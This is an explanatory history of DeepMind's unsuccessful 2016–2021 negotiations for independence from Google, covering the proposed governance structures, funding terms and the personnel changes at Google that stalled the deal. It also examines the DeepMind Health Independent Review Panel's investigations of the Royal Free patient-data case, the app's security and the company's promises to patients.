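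A company without shares would not necessarily have been independent either. Section 168 also applies to companies limited by guarantee, so a majority of the members can remove directors, and each member normally has one vote. If Google had been the only member, it would have had the same control as before. As one of fifteen members, it would have needed seven others to vote with it. The list of members was therefore the most important document after the charter. Many nonprofits make the same people both members and directors, which prevents an outside owner from dismissing the directors but leaves nobody else able to do so. This arrangement would have freed DeepMind's founders from Google's control, but the public would have had to trust the directors.

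### Leaving without permission

A company without shares cannot raise money by selling them. The founders set a funding target of $5bn, and Reid Hoffman, who had been at the SpaceX meeting, pledged $1bn. If Google refused to release the lab, the founders could leave and build the new company with outside money.

DeepMind lost £282m in 2017, about $360m at that year's exchange rate. Without its income from other Alphabet companies, the loss would have been around $430m. At that rate, $5bn would have lasted between eleven and twelve years, and Hoffman's pledge a little over two. Both estimates are on the high side, because an ambitious lab's costs tend to rise and DeepMind would have had to replace the computers Google provided.

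The founders' advisers raised two further obstacles: the staff's employment contracts and the ownership of DeepMind's intellectual property. Google's subsidiary employed the researchers, so each would have had to resign and work out any notice period. Contracts like these often restrict recruiting former colleagues, and a founder who organised a mass departure while still in his job would have risked a lawsuit. Some people would also have given up a lot of money. Hodson reported in 2019 that the founders and early employees would soon be able to leave with their payments from the acquisition, and that Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100m. One of his sources suggested that Alphabet had delayed the date when the founders could do so by two years.

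Intellectual property was probably the harder problem. British law normally gives an employer the patents and copyright in what its staff invent or write as part of their jobs, and Google owned the employer. The researchers could leave with their skills and anything they had already published, but they had no right to take DeepMind's code, trained networks or unpublished results. The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would have helped them little, since it reportedly covered only AGI, and its panel members might not have left with the founders.

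Google's consent would have made both obstacles much smaller. British law has no procedure for turning a company limited by shares into one limited by guarantee, but Google could have given its shares in DeepMind to a new company limited by guarantee. DeepMind would have kept its staff, contracts and patents under its new owner. Without consent, the founders would have had to persuade people to leave one at a time and rebuild the technology. This limited their threat, because although Google risked losing a team it could not easily replace, the founders risked becoming independent with a much weaker lab.

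### Pichai's split

Pichai offered a compromise. DeepMind's applied work, which adapted its methods for practical uses, would stay inside Google, while the research would move outside, with a technology licence linking the two. This seemed to give each side what it wanted most, since Google would keep the work closest to its business and the founders would have a separate home for AGI research.

Research would be hard to separate from commercial work. DeepMind taught programs to play video games by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and it also built software to cool Google's data centres. If a research team invented a better way for software to plan several steps ahead, and engineers found that it cut electricity bills, somebody would have to decide when the invention stopped being research, and that person would effectively decide what went to Google.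 The line would become harder to draw as AI improved. It would be least clear at AGI, when the founders most needed it, because AGI would be both the goal of the research and the most valuable product Google could hope to sell.

Ownership would therefore matter more than the labels. If the research company owned its inventions and licensed them to Google, it could permit their use in search or speech recognition and refuse military uses. It could inspect how Google used them and end the licence after a breach. It could also sue, which DeepMind could hardly do as a subsidiary. If Google owned the inventions and licensed them to the researchers, Google would hold these powers, and the researchers might have to stop work when the licence ended.

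The research company's dependence on Google's fees would have weakened even a good licence, because the company would have been reluctant to cancel its only customer's contract. Pichai's design also reversed the usual priorities of oversight, at least from the public's point of view. It would have moved research that might one day produce AGI away from Google's direct control, but kept products that already affected people under it, including any health apps that counted as applied work.

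### Fifteen billion dollars over ten years

By 2018 the negotiators had a term sheet that would give DeepMind $15bn over ten years. The total was three times what the founders had hoped to raise for the global interest company, and the yearly average of $1.5bn was roughly four times DeepMind's loss in 2017. Under the earlier designs, Alphabet could have let a formally independent lab run out of money, and the term sheet addressed that weakness. With ten years of guaranteed funding, a lab can start long projects and refuse unwelcome requests without worrying about next year's budget.

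How much independence the funding guarantee would have given DeepMind depended on its terms. If Alphabet had paid the whole sum at the start, it would have had no financial hold over DeepMind afterwards. Annual instalments would have been safer for Alphabet and worse for DeepMind, especially if Alphabet could suspend them after a disagreement about research priorities or a missed target. A contract could have limited the grounds for suspension and sent disputes to an arbitrator, but DeepMind's independence would then have depended largely on how those clauses were written.

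A term sheet records what the parties expect to agree, and usually only a few of its provisions, such as confidentiality, are binding straight away. English courts are reluctant to enforce an agreement to agree. So until the lawyers completed the binding documents, the $15bn gave the founders a strong moral argument but probably a weak legal one.

Ten years was a long commitment by the standards of corporate budgets, but it would have ended in 2028, the year by which Legg had estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence. If he was right, DeepMind might have been asking Alphabet for more money just as it approached the technology the arrangement was meant to govern. The $15bn also looks smaller in hindsight. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Mallaby's book, describes a cash-rich parent as the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic are still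 trying to find. A separate DeepMind with fixed funding would have had to look for one too once the money was spent.

### Paying its own way

Money from Alphabet or donors would have left DeepMind dependent on them, so its leaders also looked for ways to earn their own income. One idea was to save hospitals money and keep a share of the savings. DeepMind Health's contracts were a step toward this, since according to Hodson the company would earn a performance-based fee for Streams, its alert app. The idea was attractive because hospitals would pay only if the technology worked, and because the work fitted the founders' wish to do good.

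However, if DeepMind had kept a tenth of the savings, it would have needed to save hospitals £2.8bn a year to cover its 2017 loss. It had agreements with four large NHS hospitals at the end of that year, so each would have had to save £700m. An app that warns doctors about deteriorating patients could not plausibly save anywhere near that much. DeepMind would have needed many more hospitals and several more products, and public hospitals buy slowly.

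The other idea was to make money on the financial markets, and DeepMind set up a trading team to try it. Trading suited the lab's methods better than medicine did. Hodson notes that reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success, which the real world seldom supplies. Profit provides that signal in trading, much as the score does in a game. A trading business also has no patients to protect or hospital managers to persuade.

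But markets are less stable than games. The rules of Go stay the same while a program learns, whereas traders change their behaviour once somebody starts to profit from it, so a strategy that works on old prices can fail on new ones. Trading also needs capital, and nearly all of DeepMind's came from Google. A bad year could have wiped out the income that was supposed to pay the researchers' salaries. Google also had reason to be nervous, because a company that knows what people search for would face awkward questions about the information behind its trades.

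Neither plan replaced Google's money, and success alone would not have made DeepMind independent. While Google owned DeepMind, any profits from hospitals or trading belonged to a Google subsidiary, and the more DeepMind earned, the more Google would have lost by letting it go. DeepMind's own income would have helped only after a separation, or during the talks as evidence that it could survive without Google.

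### If Google changed its mind

The designs differ most clearly in how easily Google could have reversed them two years after accepting them. With the 3-3-3 board, Alphabet could have called a meeting and replaced the independents in about a month, unless it had given them special voting rights. Under Pichai's split, Google would already have controlled the applied work, and its hold on the research would have depended on who owned the inventions and who funded it. The $15bn would have been safe only if the parties had turned the term sheet into binding contracts that were hard to exit.

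The global interest company was the only design negotiated with Google that could have taken control of the whole lab away from Google. If Google had not chosen the company's members, it could not have removed the directors, sold the company or rewritten its charter. Google could still have stopped funding it, a threat serious enough that the $5bn mattered as much as the legal form.

Google owned DeepMind, so every arrangement except the walk-away plan needed its consent. The bet would have depended on Google's goodwill for as long as the bet existed, while the global interest company would have needed it only once, when Google gave up the lab. The walk-away plan would have given the founders a company that Google could not control, but they would have started without DeepMind's code, with only the colleagues who chose to follow them, and with a fifth of the money pledged.

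## How the independence talks failed, 2016 to 2021

The talks depended on who could consent for Google. Formally, that was Larry Page, who ran Alphabet and, with his co-founder Sergey Brin, held a majority of its shareholder votes. But Page left much of the decision to others, and it ended up with Sundar Pichai, who had objected since 2016. Most of the dates up to 2019 come from Mallaby's biography. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended.

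### Page's support and Pichai's objection

Page had personal reasons to like DeepMind. His father studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Hodson notes that early in his career Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company. DeepMind's founders also had good timing. AlphaGo won its match in Seoul in March 2016 in front of 280 million viewers, and by that summer the founders had a term sheet. They were asking to become an Alphabet bet, so the terms presumably followed the 3-3-3 design.

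In November 2016 Drummond, Alphabet's chief legal officer, and Pichai reversed course. DeepMind's founders had hoped that Alphabet's structure would give them autonomy, but Page had promised to let its chief executives run their own companies, and DeepMind was part of Pichai's. Page could have overruled the two men and released the lab, but he would have had to take a prized unit away from the man he had put in charge of Google a year earlier.

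Pichai argued that AI had become central to Google's search and cloud businesses. A search engine has to work out what someone means by a few typed words, and systems that learn from examples were getting better at this than rules written by engineers. The cloud business, which rents computers and software to other companies, was well behind Amazon's and Microsoft's, and AI was one of the few things that might set it apart. Google's search results did not get worse when Calico became a separate company, but Pichai could not be sure the same would be true if DeepMind did.

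WaveNet, a DeepMind program that generates natural-sounding speech, is an example of what he had in mind. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* lists it among the lab's significant contributions to Google. Google used it for the voice of its digital assistant in 2017 and began selling it to cloud customers the next year. If DeepMind had been independent, Google would have had to negotiate for WaveNet, and Amazon could have made a higher offer.

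This was a serious argument, and a licence would have answered only part of it. A licence could have given Google the right to use everything DeepMind invented, but not the power to choose what DeepMind worked on next. If Google needed better translation and DeepMind's directors preferred to study protein folding, Google would have had to persuade them, whereas as DeepMind's owner it could order the work if persuasion failed.

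The founders could have accepted all of Pichai's reasoning and still drawn the opposite conclusion. They wanted to separate DeepMind because they expected AI to become too powerful for one company to control. As search and cloud came to depend more on AI, the founders had more evidence for that view, but Google also stood to lose more by agreeing with them. Their best chance was therefore probably early, while AI still looked like a promising research project, and it may already have passed by November 2016.

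Drummond would have had legal reasons for caution as well. Alphabet's directors answer to its shareholders and would have had to explain to them why they were giving up control of a lab that had cost more than $500m. Page and Brin had enough votes to defeat the other shareholders, but those shareholders could still have sued.

### Asilomar, Mountain View and Aviemore

The argument continued in California in January 2017, with meetings at the Asilomar conference centre and at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar that month. Hassabis was among those who endorsed the resulting principles, the last of which is that superintelligence should be developed for all humanity, not for one state or organisation.

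This was very close to the founders' own argument against leaving DeepMind under Google's control. Hassabis could sign it without committing Google to anything, because the principles were not binding and the conference had no power over the lab. The people who could release DeepMind from that control worked in Mountain View, and the meetings there did not restore the previous summer's deal.

The founders then turned to their staff, the one group over which they had more influence than Google did. In June 2017 they took about 500 employees to Aviemore, a resort town in the Scottish Highlands, and announced their plan for a separate DeepMind, which Google had not agreed to. Ten days later Google replied with a red-lined draft, marked with the words its lawyers wanted to delete or change.

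The founders probably announced the plan because the threat of a walkout meant little if the staff did not know what they might be leaving for. Once 500 people had heard the plan, Google could not reject it quietly, and if it refused outright, it risked losing researchers it had spent heavily to acquire.

But the announcement also constrained the founders. They had promised their staff independence, so it was hard to settle for a few more seats on a committee. It was also hard to tell the staff that the talks were going badly, because the founders' leverage came from the staff's loyalty. Google had promised the staff nothing, so it could take its time.

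The red-lined reply was better for DeepMind than a refusal because it kept the founders' proposal as the basis for discussion. But small edits can undo such a proposal. Swapping the two companies' names in a licence, for example, is enough to change who owns the inventions. Google now controlled both the decision and the latest draft, and the founders had to negotiate to restore each deleted clause.

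The plan stayed out of the press for almost four years. Hodson's 2019 article describes the contract behind the ethics board but not the talks, although hundreds of employees had heard about them by then. He mentions strict non-disclosure agreements and the lab's tight control of its publicity. Some researchers complained to him that they needed several layers of internal approval to submit a paper.

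Secrecy may have helped the founders at first, since executives can change their minds more easily in private. Over time it seems to have helped Google more. No politician or journalist could ask Pichai when DeepMind would get its new structure, so Google faced no public pressure over the delay. The founders objected to control by one corporation, yet they negotiated privately with it. If they had gone public in 2017, they might have found allies, but they might also have immediately ended the talks and perhaps lost their jobs.

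### The signed term sheet

The plan reached Alphabet's board of directors early in 2018. A commitment of $15bn over ten years would normally need the board's approval. DeepMind's founders also obtained a signed term sheet, which was further than they had got in 2016. By then Google's objections had shaped the design, most obviously in Pichai's proposal to keep applied work inside Google.

The parties still had to turn the term sheet into contracts. They had to sort each project into research or applied work, move staff and patents to the right company, and agree a licence. DeepMind would remain a Google subsidiary until they had done all of this, so Google could keep it by doing nothing.

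In April 2018 John Giannandrea left Google to run AI at Apple. He had run both search and AI at Google, so he was responsible for much of the business that Pichai thought would suffer if DeepMind left. An agreement he could accept would have been easier for others at Google to accept. Google then split his job and put Jeff Dean, a celebrated engineer and co-founder of Google Brain, in charge of AI.

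Dean's promotion changed the politics of the deal because Google Brain and DeepMind competed for researchers, computers and credit, sometimes in the same fields. Under the term sheet, Alphabet would have guaranteed DeepMind an average of $1.5bn a year, which DeepMind could have used to hire Dean's staff. Dean had to argue for Google Brain's budget every year, so he had good reason to ask why Google should pay for such a guarantee.

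Dean's promotion could also have helped DeepMind gain independence, because Google was building up his lab and would have less need for DeepMind with a strong AI lab of its own. Mallaby counts the change among the reasons the agreement stalled, and it may well have been one, but a personnel change can't by itself explain a three-year delay. If Google had still wanted the deal, Pichai could have told Dean to complete it.

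Google later let Dean himself leave on generous terms. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation in which Google agreed to invest. Google kept its lab when Dean left, but DeepMind's founders had asked for something much larger.

In November 2018, months after the term sheet, Google announced that the DeepMind team behind Streams would join its new health division. DeepMind said everyone had agreed the move made sense. The transfer matched half of Pichai's proposed split, because it put an applied product directly under Google while the research stayed where it was. Google may not have planned it this way, but each such transfer gave it part of what the agreement offered and less reason to complete the rest. Hodson saw the danger at the time and asked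 whether Google would apply the same logic to DeepMind's work on AGI.

### Suleyman's leave and exit

Fortune (2019) reports that Suleyman lost day-to-day charge of DeepMind's health unit in the transfer, and that Google shelved the DeepMind Health brand. He went on leave in August 2019. A DeepMind spokeswoman, quoted by TweakTown, said he was "taking time out right now after 10 hectic years". At the end of the year he moved to the policy job at Google.

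The spokeswoman did not mention that some of Suleyman's staff had complained about how he treated them, or that DeepMind had brought in an outside lawyer to investigate. DeepMind did not publish the findings. When the press reported the complaints in early 2021, Suleyman apologised and accepted that he had driven people too hard. The complaints have no bearing on whether he was right about who should control AGI, and there is no evidence that Google encouraged them in order to weaken DeepMind in the talks.

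Suleyman's departure hurt DeepMind's position in the talks. It left Hassabis to continue with Legg, who had a much lower public profile. It also weakened the founders' threat to walk out. Three founders who resign together can take a large part of a lab with them, but by 2020 one of the three worked for Google.

The founders' finances may also have mattered. If Alphabet did delay their payments from the 2014 sale, as Hodson's source suggested, they had a strong reason to stay when a threat to leave would have helped them most. Few staff were leaving either. Hodson counted three AI engineers who had left since the start of 2019, and a well-known security engineer who had returned to Google.

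Still, Suleyman's leave began more than a year after the parties signed the term sheet, and the agreement had already stalled by then. His absence can help explain why nobody revived it.

Pichai's takeover of Alphabet from Page in December 2019 probably hurt DeepMind more than any other change, because DeepMind's founders could no longer appeal Pichai's refusals to a sympathetic superior. Pichai now ran both Alphabet, which owned DeepMind, and Google, which would have had to release it. Page and Brin kept their shareholder votes, but there is no sign that either used them to help the lab.

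### The end in April 2021

Google called off the talks on a more autonomous structure for DeepMind, and Hassabis told staff on a video call in late April 2021 that the effort was over. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 21 May, citing people familiar with the matter, according to an extract on Slashdot. The lab had about 1,000 employees by then, by the Journal's figure, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google DeepMind* (2021), so at most half of them could have been among the 500 at Aviemore to whom the founders had promised independence.

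Hassabis also told them that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* identifies the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) adds that it reviewed new projects and products. Suleyman already had a seat on the board, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join.

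The founders had asked for independent directors with votes, and Google gave them a committee with a majority of its own executives. Suleyman sat on the committee as a Google employee, though he had once told Page that he questioned Google's right to choose who oversaw DeepMind's work. He may have done useful work there, but Google could reassign him at any time.

DeepMind responded politely to the loss, and its spokesperson told The Verge that the lab had "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". That was probably a fair description of its daily work, since Hodson had written two years earlier that Google had not interfered much with DeepMind. The founders had never complained of too much interference at the time, but they feared what Google might do once the technology became powerful. Freedom to choose research projects in 2021 did not protect them against that.

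### Two chronologies

Mallaby and the Journal agree that DeepMind asked for independence for years and Google refused, but their accounts of when and why the effort failed are harder to reconcile. Mallaby attributes the failure of the 2018 agreement to Giannandrea's departure, Dean's promotion and Suleyman's exit, all of which had happened by the end of 2019. The Journal reports that negotiations continued until Google ended them in April 2021, about sixteen months later.

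The summaries of the Journal's report in Slashdot, The Verge and Invezz describe only options that DeepMind had proposed, and mention neither the signed term sheet nor the $15bn. Someone who read only these summaries would think that Google had turned down some requests, but in Mallaby's account the two sides had signed an outline agreement. Abandoning a signed agreement reflects worse on Google than rejecting a proposal, even if most of the terms were not legally binding.

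Analytics India Magazine, also drawing on the Journal, says the parties had negotiated for two years. Talks that ended in 2021 would then have begun in 2019, three years after the first term sheet Mallaby describes. The figure may be a mistake, since Slashdot's quotation from the Journal includes the word "years" but no number. Or the talks may have restarted in 2019 after the earlier agreement lapsed, and the Journal's sources may have known only about the later round.

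It seems more likely that the agreement faded during 2018 and 2019, and that nobody wanted to end it formally until Google did so in 2021. Hassabis would have had a reason to wait, because he had to tell people who had joined partly for his mission. Google would have had little reason to hurry, since it already owned the lab. It is unclear why Google acted in April 2021. It was reorganising its ethics work at the time, and in May it announced that it would double the size of its AI ethics research team and consolidate that research. It may have wanted to settle DeepMind's position as part of that reorganisation.

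The Journal is more reliable on how the talks ended, because its sources spoke within weeks of the video call, when the date and Hassabis's words were fresh in their memory. Mallaby interviewed people who had taken part in the talks, and his account is the better source for what the two sides had agreed before then.

### Google's money and DeepMind's principle

In the Journal's account, Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit-style structure made no financial sense after all the money it had put in. Singh gives the same reason, adding that Google was still paying for a lab that made no profit. DeepMind's accounts show how much it was paying:

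| Year | Loss | Income |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £282m | £54m billed to Alphabet companies |
| 2018 | £470m | £103m |
| 2019 | £477m before tax | |

Asecuritysite's *Towards AGI … and the continued dominance of Google …* (2019) gives the 2018 figures and reports debts of about £1bn, with a guarantee from Google. DeepMind lost about £1.2bn over the three years. A separation would also have had to deal with the debts, because a new company without shareholders could not have repaid £1bn from an income of £103m.

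DeepMind lost a lot of money, but little by Alphabet's standards. Its 2019 loss of about $660m was roughly 2% of Alphabet's $34bn profit that year. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, still watched such costs closely. Google Fiber, which built internet connections for homes, had gone on hiatus once it became clear that earning back the investment would take decades, and AI researchers wondered privately whether DeepMind would be "Porated". But Google never seems to have considered closing the lab, and it was prepared to sign a term sheet worth $1.5bn a year, more than twice the 2019 loss.

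The accounts are also a poor measure of what Google got for its money. DeepMind's main customers were other Alphabet companies, so its income depended on prices set within the group. If Google had paid £100m more for the software that cooled its data centres, DeepMind's loss would have fallen by £100m and Alphabet's profit would have stayed the same. The software's real value was disputed. One Google employee told Hodson that DeepMind wanted publicity for it so it could claim to have added value within Alphabet.

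Losses alone are a strange reason to keep a company, because giving away a loss-making unit saves the owner money. Google's objection about losses makes most sense against the designs in which Alphabet would have kept paying for DeepMind after giving up control. The objection is much weaker against the plan to raise $5bn elsewhere, because Google would have stopped paying. It would still have lost the technology, so Pichai's strategic argument must have mattered more than the losses. The money was also an easier reason to give. Few people would object to a company wanting a return on its investment, but if Google had said it needed control because the technology would be so powerful, it would have sounded like the founders' own warning.

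DeepMind based its case on its objection to control by a single company. Slashdot's readers replied within minutes that the founders had sold the lab to such a company in 2014 and could not expect to have both the money and their independence. The reply has merit. Google had paid for the lab, funded years of its research and, so far as anyone has shown, never promised in the sale to release it.

But Google had agreed to an independent ethics board as a condition of the sale. The board met once, if Isaacson is right, and then disappeared from view. The founders could fairly say they were asking for a replacement for something Google already owed them. That is a much better argument for independent oversight than for DeepMind's independence, since Google could have kept every share and met its obligation by giving outside reviewers real powers.

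Google could also answer that it had begun to police itself. After employees protested against an AI contract with the Pentagon, it published rules for its AI work, the AI Principles, in June 2018 and formed a small group to vet particular projects. According to Fortune (2019), Suleyman served on that group while he was still at DeepMind. DeepMind had its own rules too, and Singh mentions some that were meant to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons and surveillance. The two sides could probably have agreed on which uses to forbid, but they disagreed about who could change the rules later, and Google never gave way on that.

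## The Independent Review Panel at DeepMind Health, 2016 to 2018

DeepMind announced the Independent Review Panel in February 2016, together with DeepMind Health. While DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google in private, the panel's outside reviewers were free to talk to the press. For more than two years they examined the company's contracts, software and dealings with hospitals, and they published two annual reports. They could not block DeepMind's decisions, and the panel ended when Google took over the team behind Streams.

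### The Royal Free's 1.6 million records

DeepMind began working with the Royal Free, a large London hospital trust, in July 2015, after clinicians there approached the company. They chose to start with acute kidney injury, sudden damage that stops the kidneys working properly. It affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital and can be fatal, but it has few early symptoms. Doctors detect it mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. On a busy ward, hours or days could pass before anyone looked at the result. NHS England had introduced a standard algorithm to flag worrying results, and DeepMind built Streams, an app that did not use AI, to send those alerts to clinicians' phones.

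The Royal Free gave DeepMind confidential, identifiable information about 1.6 million patients in October and November 2015, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). The records covered five years, and DeepMind wanted to use them to test Streams. The original agreement, between the hospital and Google UK, did not limit the work to kidney injury. New Scientist published a critical article by Hodson in April 2016. That November, the Royal Free and DeepMind replaced the agreement with a much more detailed one.

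DeepMind had a technical reason for wanting so many records. The NHS algorithm compares a patient's creatinine with an earlier measurement, so a hospital-wide system needs past results for anyone who might be admitted. But this reason is stronger for an app in daily use than for one still being tested. When the purpose is to treat patients, British hospitals can usually share their identifiable records without asking each of them, but the Royal Free had shared the records so that DeepMind could test an unfinished app.

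In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act when it provided the records. She ruled against the hospital because it was the data controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. DeepMind, which received the records and built the product, was the data processor, handling the data on the hospital's instructions. Quartz mistakenly reported that the regulator had found DeepMind's own handling of the records unlawful.

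DeepMind accepted some of the blame. It said it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and had thought about what doctors and nurses wanted without making itself accountable to patients. "We got that wrong and we need to do better," it wrote.

DeepMind announced the panel two months before the New Scientist article, although Research Professional News describes the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, the panel's chair, Huppert, explains that the company knew its move into healthcare would attract criticism because people would worry about Google acquiring even more data. DeepMind deserves some credit for inviting scrutiny before it was in trouble. The Royal Free case came up while the reviewers were still deciding how to operate, and it became their most important work.

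### Nine reviewers and a pledge

Suleyman appointed the nine reviewers. He wrote in the 2017 report that DeepMind had decided which fields it needed and then looked for people with a reputation for integrity who could be angry and critical. "We need people like that, to yell at us," he wrote. None of the reviewers had worked with him before. They included Huppert, a former MP; Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet; the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge; and Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service. The reviewers elected Huppert chair.

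The reviewers signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing" about this. The reviewers could speak to the press at any time and ask for any information except confidential patient data. They set their own agenda. Their only duty was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind did not control its contents.

The reviewers also had a yearly budget of £50,000, about a four-thousandth of what DeepMind spent on staff in 2017, for a small secretariat and for outside experts, whom they could hire without DeepMind's approval. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind covered the difference when asked and promised more if necessary. This was generous, but the reviewers had to go back to the company they were examining whenever an investigation cost more than expected. They were unpaid, as a sign of their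 independence, and some lost money by taking part.

Hospitals could sign contracts with DeepMind without the panel's approval, and DeepMind could reject any of the panel's recommendations. The reviewers could only put pressure on DeepMind through publicity, which was a more serious threat in healthcare than in most businesses. The NHS had recently dropped care.data, a scheme for collecting patients' records centrally, after an outcry about commercial companies using them. DeepMind needed contracts with hospitals, and a hospital had good reason not to sign if its patients distrusted the company. Publicity was a much weaker threat to Alphabet, which did not depend on British hospitals for anything important.

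The panel's remit was likewise limited to DeepMind Health. Reviewers had no role in judging the hospital involved in the Royal Free case, and no right to information from the parent company, which was involved in the panel's closure.

### What the reviewers found in 2017

The panel hired Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve to find out whether DeepMind had broken the law. It asked him whether DeepMind had acted as a data controller or a data processor, whether it had breached the Data Protection Act or patients' confidence, and whether it had removed too much from the published contracts. The panel told him not to write a defence of the company, and DeepMind let him see the full documents.

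Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, and he found no evidence that it had broken its agreements with the hospital or breached confidence. The panel therefore reasoned that any legal failing in the use of records for testing was a matter for the Royal Free, and it declined to comment further. The commissioner also treated DeepMind as a processor. The panel and the commissioner mostly answered different questions, since the panel asked whether DeepMind had broken the law and the commissioner ruled on the hospital's conduct. IT Pro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* nevertheless presented them as disagreeing about the deal.

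Still, the panel was too easy on DeepMind. Its report also said that DeepMind should meet higher standards than others because the company was so close to Google. The panel should therefore have asked whether a careful company would have accepted 1.6 million identifiable records to test an app, even if the law made the hospital responsible for sending them. Instead, it criticised only the original agreement's lack of clarity.

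The campaign group medConfidential was much harsher, and likened the report to DeepMind saying "It wasn't me!" It also objected to the panel's call for a new way to test software without exposing confidential information, arguing that such methods already existed and that the company that supplied the Royal Free's records system offered one. The panel's own report partly supports this criticism. In it, the panel praised DeepMind for building a large set of simulated patient records and letting other companies test their products on it. DeepMind could apparently have done much of its early testing that way, though making the simulation realistic would have taken time.

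The security review was more impressive. The reviewers knew they could not judge software themselves, so they asked three companies for quotations and hired First Base Technologies. Over two weeks its analysts tested the app, the servers, and the connections between DeepMind's systems and others, and entered the data centre to check its physical security. They found ten weaknesses of low severity and one of medium severity, which was that any logged-in user could alter certain server files. DeepMind replied that it controlled logins too tightly for this to be a material risk, but promised to reduce the number of such files.

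The panel published First Base's security reports in full. Huppert says he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow a similar audit, and was told it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure. The panel published only a summary of Wainman's legal opinion. Huppert writes that it would have published the lawyers' conclusions whatever they were, which may be true, but readers could not check the lawyers' reasoning as they could the security tests.

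The panel also examined how Streams would work on an ordinary ward. The Royal Free had a dedicated team to respond to kidney alerts, but a typical district hospital would have to rely on clinicians with other duties. Specialists in safe equipment design found that staff could not use the screen while wearing surgical gloves, and warned that people might start ignoring alerts if there were too many. These findings were modest, but they concerned problems that could harm patients and that a company keen to expand might easily have overlooked.

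After a press briefing, Quartz reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely certain how DeepMind used AI on health data. Gaps in their understanding were likely, since they were part-time volunteers covering kidney care, eye scans and cancer treatment. The panel could pay for expert advice, but only on subjects it knew to ask about and while it had the money.

### What DeepMind changed

In *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health replied to the recommendations point by point. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's second annual report (2018) records what happened to the recommendations over the following year.

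| The panel's request in 2017 | What DeepMind did |
|---|---|
| Publish all public-sector contracts with minimal redactions | Agreed, and added its new agreements with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil to its website |
| Deal with the security weaknesses | Limited login attempts and planned several other fixes, one of which depended on outside software |
| Consult the medical Royal Colleges early | Met several of them, and told the panel it had set up an advisory board of senior health figures |
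| Plan how to engage the public | Held events and a day-long summit, and formed a group of more than 50 patients and carers |
| Consider how managers or courts might use data from Streams | Replied that it had not designed the app to monitor staff, and that hospitals could obtain logs for legal cases |
| Give reviewers longer terms and a small payment | Agreed to both, but the final terms were shorter than the panel had proposed |

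Simon Denegri, a specialist in patient involvement whom the panel hired in both years, thought DeepMind's work with the public made it a leader among AI companies. The panel agreed, and called this the most radical transformation since its first report. But it also found that DeepMind had no cohesive plan for the next stage and paid members of the patient group in shopping vouchers, which disadvantaged poorer people most.

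In places, the panel gave DeepMind the benefit of the doubt. It wrote that the company had dealt with the security issues, although DeepMind's reply on the same page listed several of the fixes as still planned. Its leniency probably did no harm, because none of the weaknesses was serious.

Publishing contracts was perhaps the most useful change, because it did not depend on the panel's continued existence. Anyone could read a published agreement and see what DeepMind was allowed to do with a hospital's data. DeepMind had already published some of its contracts before the panel's first report, but the panel persuaded it to commit to publishing every NHS contract.

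### Twelve principles and the question of Alphabet

In its second year the panel tried to move from reacting to complaints to setting a standard. It drew up twelve principles for DeepMind and any other company in healthcare technology, though Huppert's later review gives the number as ten. Several dealt with privacy, security, safe design and evidence that products worked. Under the broader ones, a company should obey the spirit of tax law, promote competition, treat its employees well and avoid excessive profits from the public sector.

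DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it by these principles and to assess itself against them every year. Its first self-assessment shows the limits of the method. Under the principle on profit, companies should run public contracts on an open-book basis as far as possible, meaning that the customer can see the costs. DeepMind wrote about fair fees and payment by results, but did not mention open books. Under the principle on obeying the law, it discussed health regulation but not tax. The panel published the answers without pointing out these gaps. It may have intended to follow up on them, but it did not publish another annual report.

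In the chapter on the business model, the reviewers considered where DeepMind Health expected its money to come from. They said they had seen no sign that the company planned to sell data or use it for advertising, and that the contracts restricted what it could do. They suggested that DeepMind might expect to profit abroad, or might be using health work to improve Alphabet's reputation or attract customers to Google's cloud services. It might also be acting out of charity. The reviewers had discussed the business model in detail with the company and knew that some questions were unsettled, but they urged it to publish what it was proposing.

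The panel had not guessed that DeepMind's founders at one point hoped hospitals would help pay for the company's independence. It isn't clear whether anyone told the panel. DeepMind could hardly have said this publicly while its talks with Google were secret, so its silence about money may have had less to do with patients than the panel feared.

The reviewers then asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind to break promises it had made that went further than the law required, and how much a new chief executive could undo. They advised DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from both DeepMind and Alphabet, and to find ways to make its public commitments reliable even after "a leadership change or decisions taken by their owners".

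The panel objected that one of DeepMind's promises about patient data might mislead people. DeepMind's website said the data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its research on breast cancer scans was going to use a Google cloud service. The reviewers did not think this endangered anyone, since many large companies used Google's cloud for its security. They asked DeepMind to explain in simple language what it was promising.

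DeepMind could have acted on the advice about ownership without Alphabet giving up any shares. For example, it could have written its promises into each hospital's contract, with a right for the hospital to leave and recover its data if another company took over the app. Hospitals could then have enforced those promises in court. A statement on a website gave patients no such protection, and if DeepMind abandoned it, the panel could only complain.

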